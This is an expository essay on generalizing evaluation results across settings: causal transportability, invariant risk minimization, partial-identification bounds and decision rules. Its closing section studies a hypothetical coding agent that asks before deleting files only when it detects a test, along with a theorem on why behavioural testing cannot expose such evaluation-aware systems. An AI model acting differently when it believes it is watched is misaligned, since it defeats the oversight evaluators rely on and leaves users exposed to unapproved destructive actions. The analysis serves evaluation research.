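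A different formula applies when the variable lies between treatment and outcome. Suppose a drug protects people mainly by lowering their cholesterol. In the Los Angeles trial, cholesterol falls for 80% of treated patients. Of those, 90% stay healthy, compared with 60% of the other treated patients, so 84% stay healthy overall. New York's records show that cholesterol falls for only 50% of the people who take the drug. Pearl and Bareinboim's formula for this case combines the trial's health figures with New York's cholesterol figures for drug takers:

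$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\,P^*(z \mid x) = 0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.75.$$

This assumes that the cities differ only in how strongly cholesterol responds to the drug, and that no hidden factor affects both who takes the drug and how their cholesterol responds.

*A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2013) gives an algorithm that takes a selection diagram and either returns a formula of this kind or fails. The paper proves that when the algorithm fails, no formula exists. These answers depend on the diagram being correct, which the algorithm assumes. If $S$ points to every variable, the trial in the source does not help. Pearl and Bareinboim acknowledge that knowing which mechanisms two populations share is more demanding than knowing the causal structure of one.

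Diagrams also omit information that can make the task easier. *Transportability Analyses in Comparative Effectiveness Research*, a set of principles endorsed by the International Society for Pharmacoepidemiology, notes that diagrams do not show the scale on which researchers measure an effect. Suppose the Los Angeles treatment raises recovery by 20 points among both the young and the old. It then adds 20 points in any city, whatever its age mix, even though recovery rates vary between cities. Similarly, if model A beats model B by 8 points on every kind of patient, it will do so at any hospital that differs only in its mix of patients.

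### When no formula exists

The algorithm fails on a diagram with only two observed variables, treatment and recovery, if $S$ points to recovery and a hidden factor affects both treatment and recovery. Bareinboim and Pearl construct two models that agree on Los Angeles but differ on New York. In both models, half of all patients have a hidden trait, and in both cities patients with the trait choose the treatment while the others refuse it. In Los Angeles, patients recover if they have either the trait or the treatment, but not both. In New York, patients recover under model 1 if they have both the trait and the treatment, or neither. Under model 2, every New York patient recovers, regardless of trait or treatment.

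| Share of patients who recover | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles, patients choose | 0% | 0% |
| Los Angeles trial, either group | 50% | 50% |
| New York, patients choose | 100% | 100% |
| New York, everyone treated | 50% | 100% |

(The last line of the paper's proof swaps the two figures in the bottom row, which does not affect the result.)

The models agree on every possible experiment in Los Angeles and on everything researchers could passively observe in New York. By the earlier argument about estimates, any estimate of recovery under universal treatment has a worst-case expected error of at least 25 points. New York's health authority can still safely let patients choose for themselves, because everyone then recovers under both models.

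The example needs both the hidden trait and the difference between the cities in how patients recover. Without the trait, New York's records would show how well the treatment works there. If the cities did not differ, the Los Angeles result would hold in New York.

Hidden factors of this kind also occur in the logs of AI systems. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes a router, a program that sends each query to one of several language models. If the router sends harder queries to the larger model, that model may have a lower success rate in the logs even if it is better. To predict from the logs what would happen if the larger model handled every query, a developer has to assume that the recorded information accounts for the difference in difficulty.

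Deploying a system can also change the outcome it predicts. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2024), in *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems*, study systems that warn of bad outcomes so that someone can prevent them. If a hospital's system flags patients who are likely to deteriorate and nurses act on the warnings, fewer of those patients deteriorate. A model retrained on the new records would underestimate the risk, and if it issued fewer warnings, more patients would deteriorate again.

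Boeken and colleagues show that when nobody can randomize deployment, the causal model alone is not enough to estimate its effect. They propose measuring a *domain pivot*, a set of variables that accounts for deployment's entire effect on the outcome. At the hospital, these might be the patient's condition and the treatment given. The evaluator would have to record these variables with and without the system, and assume that warnings affect patients only by changing their treatment.

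### Relations that hold in several sources

Testing in several source environments can show which relations change. The features $u$ and $v$ from the earlier example always agree in the benchmark, so the benchmark cannot show which is the shortcut. Suppose a second benchmark comes from other clinics, where $u$ still matches the diagnosis in 90% of cases but $v$ matches it in only 75%. This result rules out hypotheses in which $v$ is equally reliable everywhere and makes $u$ a candidate for the stable feature, but $u$ could still fail at the hospital.

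Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues turned this idea into a training method in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019). The method looks for a representation of the data on which a single classifier is optimal in every source environment. They tested it on the task of separating low handwritten digits from high ones, with the digits coloured red or green. They deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the images, which limited a classifier using only shape to at most 75% accuracy. Colour matched the label in 90% of images in one training set and 80% in the other, but in only 10% of target images. A classifier trained in the ordinary way relied on colour and got about 17% of target images right, while one trained with invariant risk minimization got about 67%.

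The method could reject colour because the probability of a label given the colour differed between the two training sets. If colour had matched the label 85% of the time in both, it would have looked as stable as shape. Two environments may not be enough when there are several accidental features, even if each feature varies.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two clinics record two accidental measurements for each patient. Among positive cases, the measurements average 2 and 1 at the first clinic, and 1 and 2 at the second. Among negative cases, they average −2 and −1 at the first, and −1 and −2 at the second. Each measurement has independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. Each measurement relates to the diagnosis differently at the two clinics, but their sum averages 3 among positive cases and −3 among negative ones at both. A classifier based on the sum therefore satisfies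 the requirement, and it is right 98% of the time at either clinic. At a hospital where both measurements average −1 among positive cases and 1 among negative ones, it is right 8% of the time.

A third clinic where both measurements average 2 among positive cases would show that the sum is not stable, because it would average 4 there. No other weighted sum of the two measurements would look both stable and useful at all three clinics. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2021) proves a general result of this kind for linear models. Roughly, the number of environments has to exceed the number of accidental features. The paper also shows that with nonlinear models, invariant risk minimization can fail badly when the target is unlike the training environments.

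*Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift* (Ruan, Dubois and Maddison, 2022) gives a more general reason to expect such failures. In its setting, a learner chooses a representation using a source environment, then faces a target environment whose inputs lie outside the source. For every target on which the chosen representation beats a constant one, which treats all inputs alike, there are many on which it does worse. Ruan and colleagues suggest this may be why methods designed to generalize to new environments rarely beat ordinary training in standard comparisons.

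Knowledge about the target can remove the problem. Ruan and colleagues point to CLIP, an image model trained on 400 million pairs of images and text. A sketch and a photograph of a dog look different, but people describe them in similar words, so the text links the two kinds of image. This works only for tasks where the description contains the information needed, so the caption "chest X-ray" would not help anyone diagnose pneumonia.

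### What an agent must know to adapt

Richens and Everitt, in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (2024), show that an agent that performs well under a wide set of shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. They model each shift as an intervention that changes how some variables get their values, and they include mixtures of interventions. They assume that the agent knows which shift has occurred, that its decision affects its payoff but not the other variables that determine the payoff, and that no single decision rule is best under every shift. If the agent's regret is at most $\delta$ under every shift in the set, its choices are enough to recover the approximate model, which becomes exact as $\delta$ falls to zero.

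An agent's choices can reveal probabilities. Suppose an agent can treat a patient, which is worth 1 if the patient is ill and −1 otherwise, or do nothing, which is worth 0. Let $p$ be the unknown share of patients who become ill under some intervention. If a fraction $q$ of patients receive that intervention and all the others stay healthy, treatment is worth $2qp - 1$ on average, so an agent with no regret starts treating when $q$ exceeds $1/(2p)$. If it switches at $q = 0.625$, then $p$ must be 0.8. If its regret may be as high as 0.1, the same switch shows only that $p$ lies between 0.72 and 0.88.

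The theorem assumes that the agent already does well under a wide range of shifts, so it does not help an evaluator who has only source results. It does imply that if no approximate causal model can be recovered from an agent's choices, the agent must have high regret under at least one of those shifts. Doing well under all of them therefore requires the same kind of knowledge that a researcher needs to draw a selection diagram.

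Later work relaxes some of the conditions. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) reports that Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) extended the result to sequences of decisions in which the agent's actions can affect the environment. The 2026 paper itself studies agents that have to infer which environment they are in from their own experience. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves a similar result for one fixed environment, that agents pursuing many multi-step goals must have learned an approximate model of how their actions change the environment's state.

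*What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) replaces the worst-case limit on regret with a limit on average regret, and allows agents that choose at random. Low average regret still reveals approximately what each action would do, but not counterfactuals, such as what would have happened to the same patient under another treatment. Suppose each of two treatments cures half of all patients. An agent that has to choose one treatment for everyone does equally well whether the treatments cure the same half or opposite halves.

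### Why believe the assumption?

The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) why agreement with past observations is not enough to establish a hypothesis. An emerald is "grue" if it is examined before a certain time and is green, or if it is not examined before then and is blue. All emeralds examined before that time are both green and grue, so "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the same observations. But they imply different colors for the first emerald examined afterwards. If the source is the period before that time and the target is the period after it, the two hypotheses are source-indistinguishable.

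Reynolds applies the example to a benchmark of legal questions. A high score could mean that a model is good at legal reasoning in general, at answering questions about a supplied text, or at recognizing patterns in questions from familiar sources. All three explanations can fit the results on every test question and still lead to different predictions about how the model would handle a request that requires finding current law.

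Goodman's own answer was *entrenchment*. People have often used "green" to make successful predictions, and nobody has done so with "grue". This gives some reason to prefer the "green" hypothesis, but the record for AI systems is short and can change quickly. Reynolds cites a preliminary analysis by Krakauer (2026) of models' scores on four benchmarks. A single factor accounted for 92% of the variation among models from 2023 and 2024, but only 64% once models that reason at length before answering appeared. Other philosophers rely more on background theory and causal structure, which seems a better guide for new systems if we know enough about how those systems work.

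Relying on causal structure has another problem, which Hugh LaFollette and Niall Shanks raised against animal experiments in the 1990s. To infer from rats that a substance causes cancer in humans, a researcher must know that rats and humans do not differ in any relevant way. But it seems she can learn this only by finding out how the substance affects humans, which would make the rat experiment unnecessary. Daniel Steel called this the *extrapolator's circle* in *Across the Boundaries* (2008). A hospital faces the same circle if it can show that a benchmark resembles its own conditions only by measuring the model's accuracy under those conditions.

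Steel replies that researchers can compare selected stages of a mechanism without knowing the final outcome in the target. They first work out the mechanism in the source, then compare the stages where source and target are most likely to differ. A late stage can be especially informative, because earlier differences that matter should show up there too. One example is aflatoxin, a mould toxin that causes liver cancer in rats but much less readily in mice, which break down its harmful product more effectively. Comparisons of how rats, mice and humans process the toxin suggested that humans resemble rats more closely than mice, so researchers did not have to give people the toxin and wait for tumours.

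The cholesterol formula has the same logic. Researchers measure cholesterol in New York and take the last step, from cholesterol to health, from the Los Angeles trial. The argument is not circular, because they don't have to know in advance how many New Yorkers would stay healthy. But they have to assume that the last step is the same in both cities. If the drug also harmed some New Yorkers without affecting their cholesterol, the formula would still give 75%, and the true figure would be lower.

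Steel's reply therefore works best when researchers understand the mechanism and can observe the right stage in the target. It supports claims about whether an effect exists better than claims about its exact size, because small differences at several stages can add up. For the X-ray model, painting over the stamps could provide good evidence against the marker hypothesis without any confirmed diagnoses, but it would not rule out that the model relies on another feature nobody had thought to check.

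### Sound steps that do not join

Reynolds proposes a *projectibility audit* to find where a chain of sound inferences breaks. The audit records five things about both ends of every inference: the system tested, the population of cases, the conditions of use, the outcome measured and the period covered. If the end of one inference differs from the start of the next in any of these, the evaluator needs evidence to connect them.

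In Reynolds's example, a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when it has the relevant text, and lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in drafts from a research tool. Both claims are true, but neither covers cases that the tool fails to find. If it misses a controlling case on 20% of requests and the lawyers don't run their own search, a fifth of the final memos are defective. Similarly, vendors of commercial legal research tools advertised them as free of hallucinations because they searched trusted databases. When Magesh and colleagues (2025) tested two of these tools, each hallucinated on more than 17% of queries.

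Two results can also fail to combine even when all five descriptions match. Suppose a benchmark correctly predicts that system H will produce fewer defective drafts than system L, and reviewers catch 90% of the defects across both systems' drafts combined. Reynolds points out that the better system's errors may be harder to see. The invented figures below show how much this can matter when each system handles the same number of requests.

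| | System H | System L |
|---|---|---|
| Defective drafts | 10% | 40% |
| Defects that reviewers catch | 60% | 97.5% |
| Defects remaining, predicted from the 90% average | 1% | 4% |
| Defects actually remaining | 4% | 1% |

Someone who relied on the average catch rate would choose H, although L produces fewer defective memos after review. To combine the two results, the evaluator has to assume that reviewers are equally likely to catch a defect whatever the system's benchmark score. This is a linking assumption about the reviewers, and the evaluator cannot check it from their average catch rate alone.

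The same problem can arise when a developer publishes only an average. Reynolds describes data from an experiment that added irrelevant text to benchmark questions, across 32 combinations of model and benchmark. The average score typically changed by 0.7 percentage points, but scores on individual questions typically changed by 6.8 points, and these changes mostly cancelled out. If a law firm's requests resemble the questions whose scores fell, the firm would need the scores on individual questions to find out.

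Reynolds describes an audit for a law firm that wants to use a research assistant and accepts defects in at most 3% of reviewed memos. In his invented results, lawyers review 200 memos for each type of request. On questions about termination clauses, one memo is still defective after review, and the 95% upper bound on the defect rate is 2.35%, so the results support that use. When irrelevant cases are mixed into the search results, two memos are defective and the bound rises to 3.11%, so the results don't settle whether the assistant meets the firm's limit. On questions about reasonable notice, 18 memos are defective, so the firm should not use the assistant for those questions.

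The firm can act on these results without knowing whether the benchmark measures legal reasoning. But because it tested only one system, it can't confirm from them that the benchmark predicts performance at the firm. To find out, it would have to compare several systems' benchmark scores with their defect rates on the same requests.

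## Bounds and decisions when performance is not identified

Often nobody can defend a linking assumption strong enough to give target performance a single value. The evaluator can still work out which values remain possible, and sometimes all of them lead to the same decision.

### Worst-case bounds

Suppose that 80% of a hospital's X-ray patients are adults and 20% are children. The benchmark contains only adults, and the model gets 95% of them right. The hospital has good reason to think that this figure holds for its own adults, but it knows nothing about the model's accuracy on children, $x$. Accuracy over all patients is

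$$0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2x = 0.76 + 0.2x.$$

Since $x$ lies between 0 and 1, overall accuracy lies between 76% and 96%. If the hospital deploys any model with an accuracy above 75%, it can deploy this one without knowing the exact figure. If the threshold is 85%, the evidence doesn't show whether the model exceeds it.

*Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) credits this kind of bound to a 1989 paper by Manski on outcomes that researchers observe for only part of a population. If a share $u$ of the outcomes is missing, and the others average $m$ on a scale from 0 to 1, then

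$$(1-u)\,m \;\le\; \text{population mean} \;\le\; (1-u)\,m + u.$$

The interval has width $u$, so testing more adults cannot narrow it below 20 points. More tests do make its endpoints more certain, which matters when a threshold is close. The model is guaranteed to clear 75% overall only if it gets more than 93.75% of adults right. If the score of 95% comes from 400 images, the one-sided 95% lower confidence limit is about 93.2%, which is too low. With the same score, the hospital would need just over 800 images to raise the limit above 93.75%.

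The bound holds no matter how children's X-rays might mislead the model, because $x$ is always between 0 and 1. But it assumes that the adult figure is the same at the hospital as on the benchmark.

Further assumptions narrow the interval. An evaluator who reports 95% has assumed that the model does as well on children as on adults. Stronger assumptions give sharper but less believable conclusions, a trade-off Manski calls the law of decreasing credibility. The hospital can look for the weakest assumption sufficient to answer its question. For overall accuracy to exceed 85%, the model must be correct for more than 45% of children. If radiologists can justify that assumption, the hospital can deploy the model without settling on a value for $x$.

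Several wide intervals can also combine into a narrow one. In an example of Manski's, the records of three clinicians limit a survival probability to 0.4–0.7, 0.2–0.6 and 0.5–1. If the probability is the same for all three clinicians' patients, it must lie where the intervals overlap, between 0.5 and 0.6. This range follows from the second and third intervals alone, even though the first is the narrowest.

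Ranking two models is harder. Suppose a second model gets 85% of adults right. The first model's lead on adults is worth 8 points overall, but results on children could add or subtract up to 20 points, so its overall lead is between −12 and 28 points. Only a lead of more than 25 points on adults would guarantee an overall lead.

The problem is worse if each patient's record shows the result of only one model, as in a router's logs. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) says that worst-case bounds on a treatment effect often include zero, which makes them uninteresting in practice. Without further assumptions they always include zero, because every patient's missing outcome could equal the observed one. The book also says that the statistician William Cochran considered worst-case bounds for surveys with missing answers but abandoned them as too conservative. It is fair to object to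 the width of the bounds if the evaluator knows something they don't use. Otherwise, reporting a single figure would only hide how much of it she had assumed.

### Limits on the size of a shift

The evaluator may not be able to divide cases into tested and untested kinds, but may still believe that the two environments are similar overall. Let $d$ be the total variation distance between the source and target distributions of cases, where a case is an image together with its correct diagnosis. As in Srivastava's proof, we can draw pairs, one case from each environment, that are identical with probability $1-d$. If the model behaves the same way in both places, its expected scores on identical cases are equal. On the remaining pairs, two scores between 0 and 1 can differ by at most 1. Averaging over all pairs gives

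$$|F_{\text{target}} - F_{\text{source}}| \;\le\; d.$$

A model that scores 90% on the benchmark therefore gets between 85% and 95% in any target within a distance of 0.05.

If the hospital's adults are just like the benchmark's, the children put the hospital at a distance of 0.2 from the benchmark. The formula then gives a range of 75% to 100%, which is wider than 76% to 96% and no longer settles whether accuracy is above 75%. The formula uses only the size of the shift, so it allows for the children having replaced only adults the model would have got right.

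Source tests cannot determine $d$, because they give information about only one of the two distributions. The same benchmark is at distance 0 from a hospital with identical cases and at distance 1 from a hospital with no cases in common. Unlabelled target images can show that $d$ is large. In the stamp example, $d$ is at least 0.4, the share of hospital images with a patch but no stamp. But they can't show that $d$ is small unless covariate shift holds, in which case $d$ equals the distance between the two image distributions. Without covariate shift, an evaluator who puts $d$ at 0.05 is making a linking assumption that needs justification.

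### Differences in difficulty

A benchmark may contain a different mix of easy and hard questions from the one users ask. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, prove a limit on how far this can distort the difference in score between two models. They place every question on a difficulty scale from 0 to 1. Let $\Delta(z)$ be the first model's lead on questions of difficulty $z$, and suppose that it changes by at most $L$ times the distance moved along the scale. Let $W$ be the average distance by which someone would have to move the benchmark's questions along the scale to reproduce the target's mix, using the shortest moves possible. (This is the 1-Wasserstein distance.) Then

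$$|\text{lead on the benchmark} - \text{lead in the target}| \;\le\; L\,W.$$

The proof pairs each benchmark question with a target question. Within a pair, the lead differs by at most $L$ times the distance between the two difficulties. Averaging over the pairs gives a bound for any pairing, and the pairing with the shortest average distance gives $LW$.

If $L$ is 0.5 and $W$ is 0.1, the lead can change by at most 5 points, so a model that leads by 8 points on the benchmark leads by at least 3 in the target. Sun and colleagues state their condition for an unchanged ranking in terms of the target lead, which the evaluator doesn't know, but the same inequality works with the benchmark lead.

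Measured leads also contain sampling error. For $n$ questions with $k$ independent runs each, Sun and colleagues add $\sqrt{2\ln(2/\delta)/(nk)}$ to the limit, which then holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. For 500 questions at 95% probability, this adds about 12 points if each question is run once and about 2 points if each is run 32 times. A measured lead of 8 points would be safe only with 32 runs.

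Sun and colleagues estimated question difficulty for 25 benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, coding and medicine, using results from models with a wide range of ability. Ten were at least 0.10 away from an even spread of difficulties, and ScienceQA was the furthest, at 0.178. They chose the even spread because it is the only target mix that preserves the average lead however that lead is distributed along the scale. This makes it a neutral default, but users' questions may not be evenly spread, so these distances do not measure how far a benchmark is from any real deployment.

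To apply the theorem to a deployment, an evaluator needs the mix of difficulties there and a value for $L$. She must also assume that only difficulty affects the lead. A benchmark question and a customer's question could be equally hard and still favour different models, in which case the bound could fail.

The value of $L$ is hardest to check where the benchmark has no questions. On AMC23, a set of 40 competition maths problems, the widest gap between neighbouring difficulties covers 0.217 of the difficulty scale. Sun and colleagues prove that an improvement confined to a gap can go undetected no matter how many times the benchmark is rerun. Their proof allows performance to jump at the edges of the gap, but if $L$ were 0.5, an improvement that was zero at both edges could reach only about 5 points in the middle. New questions would reveal more than reruns, so they had a language model rewrite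 existing questions to have difficulties within the gaps. Adding three questions to each of eight benchmarks reduced the combined width of the three largest gaps by 21% to 39%.

### Evidence that settles an action

The adult score was enough to decide whether the hospital's model passed a threshold of 75% because every possible value of $x$ led to the same answer. Mansouri and Arai (2026), in *Deployment-complete benchmarking*, turn this idea into a test for benchmarks. They group candidates, such as models or chemical compounds, that have the same benchmark evidence. A benchmark is complete for a decision if, within each group, the same action is right for every candidate. A group is *mixed* if its members require different actions.

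This is the condition for identification, applied to an action instead of a performance level. If every group has a single right action, the evaluator can write a table that gives the action for each piece of evidence. But if a group's members require different actions, no average, ranking or confidence score computed from the same evidence can tell them apart, since they all get the same value.

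Mansouri and Arai first simulated candidates for which the benchmark measured some properties and deployment depended on another. They built intervals by *conformal prediction*, which uses errors on known cases to set an interval's width so that it contains the true value a chosen share of the time, here 95%. The intervals contained the benchmark value in 94.98% of cases but the deployment value in only 10.07%. Wider intervals, which allowed for the part of the deployment property that the benchmark missed, contained the deployment value in 94.91% of cases. Building these required a limit on how much the missing part could vary. Mansouri and Arai knew this limit because they had designed the simulation, but an evaluator with a real benchmark would have to assume one.

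Even exact benchmark values determined the action for only 45.4% of candidates when the missing part was largest.

The main tests on real data used Tox21, a collection of toxicity tests on chemical compounds, and JARVIS, a materials database. For Tox21, the evidence was a compound's results in seven laboratory tests, and the decision depended on its result in another, SR-p53. For JARVIS, the evidence was a model's prediction of a material's formation energy, and the decision depended on whether the material's band gap, which affects how it conducts electricity, exceeded 1 electronvolt. One policy used only the benchmark evidence and followed the majority of similar known cases. The other decided immediately only when all similar known cases agreed, and otherwise measured the missing property.

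| | Tox21 | JARVIS |
|---|---|---|
| False decisions, benchmark evidence alone | 1.19% | 20.3% |
| Candidates decided without measuring the missing property | 0.66% | 2.46% |
| False decisions after measuring the rest | 0.027% | 0.128% |
| Break-even cost of a measurement, relative to a false decision | 1.18% | 20.7% |

The drop from 20.3% to 0.128% is large mainly because the second policy measured more than 97% of materials. All the remaining errors came from candidates it decided without measurement. By these averages, about 5% of those decisions were wrong in JARVIS and about 4% in Tox21. The Tox21 figure is worse than the majority policy's 1.19% error rate over all compounds. A likely reason is that the second policy skipped measurement in any group with at least 50 known compounds that all had the same result, and some groups will meet this condition by chance.

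Mansouri and Arai report that 97.9% of Tox21 groups were mixed, weighted by the number of compounds in each group. This figure can be high even when the error rate is low (here 1.19%), because a single exception is enough to make a large group mixed. It also depends on how finely the evaluator groups the candidates. In JARVIS, the median share of materials in unmixed groups rose from 0% to 27% when group size fell from about 280 to 10. The error rate from following the majority changed much less, from 19.3% to 17.7%, so it is a more stable measure of how useful the evidence is.

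The missing information can come from sources other than measuring the target property of each candidate. Mansouri and Arai trained a classifier on known SR-p53 results and had it classify a compound only when its confidence was high. With the seven tests as input, it classified 1.55% of new compounds. When they added a description of each compound's molecular structure, it classified 92.0%, with errors on 0.95%.

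These tests, and smaller ones on handwritten digits and on materials for quantum devices, cover chemistry, materials and vision. None involves deployed language models. Two language models will rarely have exactly the same record of answers, so an evaluator would have to choose which records to treat as equivalent, and that choice would affect the share of mixed groups.

### Decision rules under ambiguity

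The hospital still has to choose a system when the evidence is compatible with both good and bad performance. Suppose its current system is right for 80% of adults and 80% of children. The new model's overall accuracy could be anywhere from 76% to 96%, so it could be better or worse. The hospital knows which values are possible but has no credible probabilities for them, a situation decision theorists call *ambiguity*.

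If the hospital had a credible prior, it could compare expected accuracies. The new model would have the higher expected accuracy if the hospital expected it to get more than 20% of children right. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory*, consider this approach appealing only when the prior has a credible basis.

*Maximin* chooses the option with the best worst case. A hospital that follows this rule keeps the present system, because 80% is more than the new model's worst case of 76%. *Minimax regret* chooses the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. The new model could be at most 4 points worse than the present system but up to 16 points better, so a hospital that follows this rule buys it.

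Manski gives the general comparison for two options, A and B, whose performance can independently take any value from $L_A$ to $U_A$ and from $L_B$ to $U_B$. If neither is certain to be better, maximin favours the option with the higher lower bound. Minimax regret favours A if

$$U_B - L_A \;<\; U_A - L_B.$$

Rearranging gives $L_A + U_A > L_B + U_B$, so the rule is to choose the system whose interval has the higher midpoint. The midpoints here are 86% for the new model and 80% for the present system.

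The hospital could also split its patients between the two systems at random. The split with the smallest maximum regret gives the new model 80% of patients and the present system 20%. The regret is then 3.2 points whether the new model fails on every child ($0.8 \times 4$) or gets every child right ($0.2 \times 16$). With many patients, the actual regret will be close to this figure, which would not be true if the hospital chose one system at random for all patients.

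The midpoint also minimises maximum regret when the hospital wants a forecast and measures error by its square. Dominitz and Manski report a formula for a forecast of this kind, based on $K$ observed outcomes when a share $u$ of the population is unobserved. Its maximum regret is

$$\tfrac14\left[\frac{(1-u)^2}{K} + u^2\right].$$

With $u = 0.2$, this is 0.0116 for 100 observed outcomes and 0.0100 for an unlimited number. Almost all of the regret comes from the children, so testing more adults barely reduces it.

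*Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) uses maximum regret to evaluate a common shortcut, in which a decision maker with evidence about one group of people assumes that everyone else has the same risk. Manski and two colleagues have also used minimax regret to compare climate policies. They could not tell from past climate data which model was best, so they considered several and looked for a policy that would not do too badly under any of them.

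### Abstaining

The hospital knows which patients are children, so it can use the new model for adults and keep the present system for children. The overall accuracy is then $0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.80 = 0.92$, whatever the value of $x$.

| Option | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present system for everyone | 80% | 80% | 16 points |
| New model for everyone | 76% | 96% | 16 points |
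| New model for adults, present system for children | 92% | 92% | 4 points |

Both maximin and minimax regret now favour using the new model for adults and another system for children. A hospital with a prior over the new model's accuracy on children would use the model for everyone only if the expected accuracy were above 80%. Dividing patients this way works because age is easy to observe and another system is available. It would be harder if the hospital could not easily tell untested cases from tested ones.

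The table also shows that an option's largest regret depends on the alternatives. The new model's largest regret is 4 points when the only alternative is the present system and 16 when the divided arrangement is also available, although the model has not changed. Minimax regret can therefore rank two options differently depending on what else is available, which is an awkward feature of the rule.

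A model can abstain from using a feature as well as from handling a case. Kostin, Gnecco and Yang, in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (NeurIPS 2024), study linear prediction from several training environments. The training data show how the outcome responds to changes in some directions, but the target may shift in others. For each account of the data that fits the training environments, one can calculate a model's largest expected squared error over a given set of shifts. When shifts in new directions are possible, this error differs between accounts. The researchers therefore look for the model that minimizes the largest of these errors.

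A single feature is enough to show what follows. Suppose that its true effect on the outcome, $\beta$, could be anything from $-C$ to $C$, that the model gives it weight $b$, and that the feature shifts by $s$ in the target. The shift adds an error of $s(\beta - b)$ to the prediction, so the worst squared error from this source is

$$s^2\,(C + |b|)^2.$$

This is smallest when $b = 0$. With $C = 1$ and $s = 2$, it is 4 for a model that doesn't use the feature and 9 for one that gives it a weight of 0.5. However, the feature may improve prediction where nothing has shifted. Kostin and colleagues prove that the best model doesn't use the new directions at all once the possible shift is large enough, and uses them partly when it is smaller. Even the best model's worst-case error grows in proportion to $s^2$ when the shift is large.

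They also tested the method on measurements of gene activity in single cells. Each of 28 tasks was to predict one gene's activity from three others. The training data combined untreated cells with cells that had one of the three predictor genes switched off. When the test cells had the same gene switched off as in training, existing methods designed for known directions of shift did best. When a third or more of the test cells had a different predictor gene switched off, these methods did worse than ordinary regression, and the new method did best. These results on real data are encouraging, but the theory covers only linear models and requires a value for $C$, which the training data do not supply.

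### The cost of caution

Worst-case rules may rule out useful deployments. If the hospital had to choose one system for everyone, maximin would lead it to reject the new model whenever more than about 16% of its patients were children, even if everyone involved expected the model to do well on them. Almost any new system encounters some untested cases, and all of these count as certain failures under the rule. Dominitz and Manski recall that the statistician Leonard Savage called Wald's version of the rule "ultrapessimistic".

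Part of the problem can come from including implausible possibilities rather than from the maximin rule itself. Few radiologists would believe that a model with 95% accuracy on adults could get every child wrong. If they can defend a minimum of 20% on children, the new model's worst case is 80% and maximin no longer counts against it. This only helps if the minimum is based on something other than a wish to deploy the model.

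Minimax regret avoids some of the pessimism because it also counts what the hospital loses by keeping the present system. It does not always favour the new model, though, because some errors are worse than others. Suppose an error on a child does $c$ times as much harm as an error on an adult. In units of one adult error per 100 patients, the new model's largest regret is $16c - 12$ and the present system's is $12 + 4c$. These are equal at $c = 2$, so if errors on children are more than twice as harmful, a hospital that minimises maximum regret also keeps the present system, unless it can divide the patients.

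A hospital could also take a middle course by weighting both the worst and best outcomes, as the economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested in 1951. Under his rule, the hospital would buy the new model for everyone unless it gave the worst case more than 80% of the weight. The weight reflects how cautious the hospital wants to be, and the test results don't determine it.

All of these rules start from a list of possibilities, and Manski acknowledges that decision theory does not deal with possibilities that nobody has listed. If many of the hospital's adults are imaged on a type of scanner missing from the benchmark, and nobody has noticed, the 95% may not apply to them. True accuracy could then be below 76%, and even the divided arrangement could do worse than the present system.

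## Systems that can tell testing from use

A company wants to buy a coding agent, an AI system that edits files and runs programs on its own, and needs one that asks before deleting anything. On the *steady* hypothesis, the agent always asks. On the *test-dependent* hypothesis, it asks only when its surroundings look like a test, for instance because the project folder has no history. The hypotheses differ only about the agent.

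If the agent recognises every test, it will ask in every test under both hypotheses. The hypotheses are source-indistinguishable because they differ only in what the agent does when nothing looks like a test. Suppose the agent handles 95% of test jobs properly. On the company's real jobs, it would handle 95% properly if it is steady but only 75% if it is test-dependent. The company's present tool handles 85% either way. The wrong choice would therefore lower the share of jobs handled properly by 10 percentage points under either hypothesis. By the two-hypothesis theorem, no amount of testing can guarantee an expected regret below 5 points.

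Running more tests of the same kind does not show how such an agent behaves in use. Snow was rare on the self-driving car's test trips, but enough trips would include some. If every test looks like a test, the agent asks before deleting in all of them, however many are run.

### Santos-Grueiro's theorem

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) formalizes this argument. An *evaluation regime* $E$ is a finite test procedure that fixes the set $\mathcal{H}_E$ of histories, or sequences of inputs and responses, that the evaluator can observe. The system may also receive a signal $Z$ correlated with the regime, such as wording typical of safety tests. A hypothesis $\theta$ determines $\pi_\theta(a \mid h, z)$, the probability of each action $a$ given the history $h$ and the signal's value $z$.

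Santos-Grueiro calls a system *evaluation-aware* if its behaviour depends on such a signal. (Other researchers use the term for the ability to recognise a test, whether or not behaviour changes.) The *indistinguishability set* of a hypothesis contains every hypothesis that gives the evaluator's data the same distribution. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The evaluator observes only behaviour, and only on the finite set $\mathcal{H}_E$.
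- The possible policies include some that respond to the signal.
- Two hypotheses imply the same behaviour on every tested history and different behaviour on some untested ones.

It concludes that no test within the regime can tell these two hypotheses apart. Every test record has the same probability under both, as in the two-hypothesis theorem.

The result depends almost entirely on the third assumption, and the proof never uses the second. Two systems can differ on untested histories without receiving any signal. The signal matters when a real user sends exactly what an evaluator sent. A system can misbehave then without revealing it in tests only if the signal that triggers the misbehaviour never occurs in testing. For repeated conversations, having some information about the regime is therefore not enough to create indistinguishable hypotheses, though Santos-Grueiro writes that any information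 is. If 5% of tests look real to the coding agent, it will delete files without asking in some of them, and enough tests will expose it.

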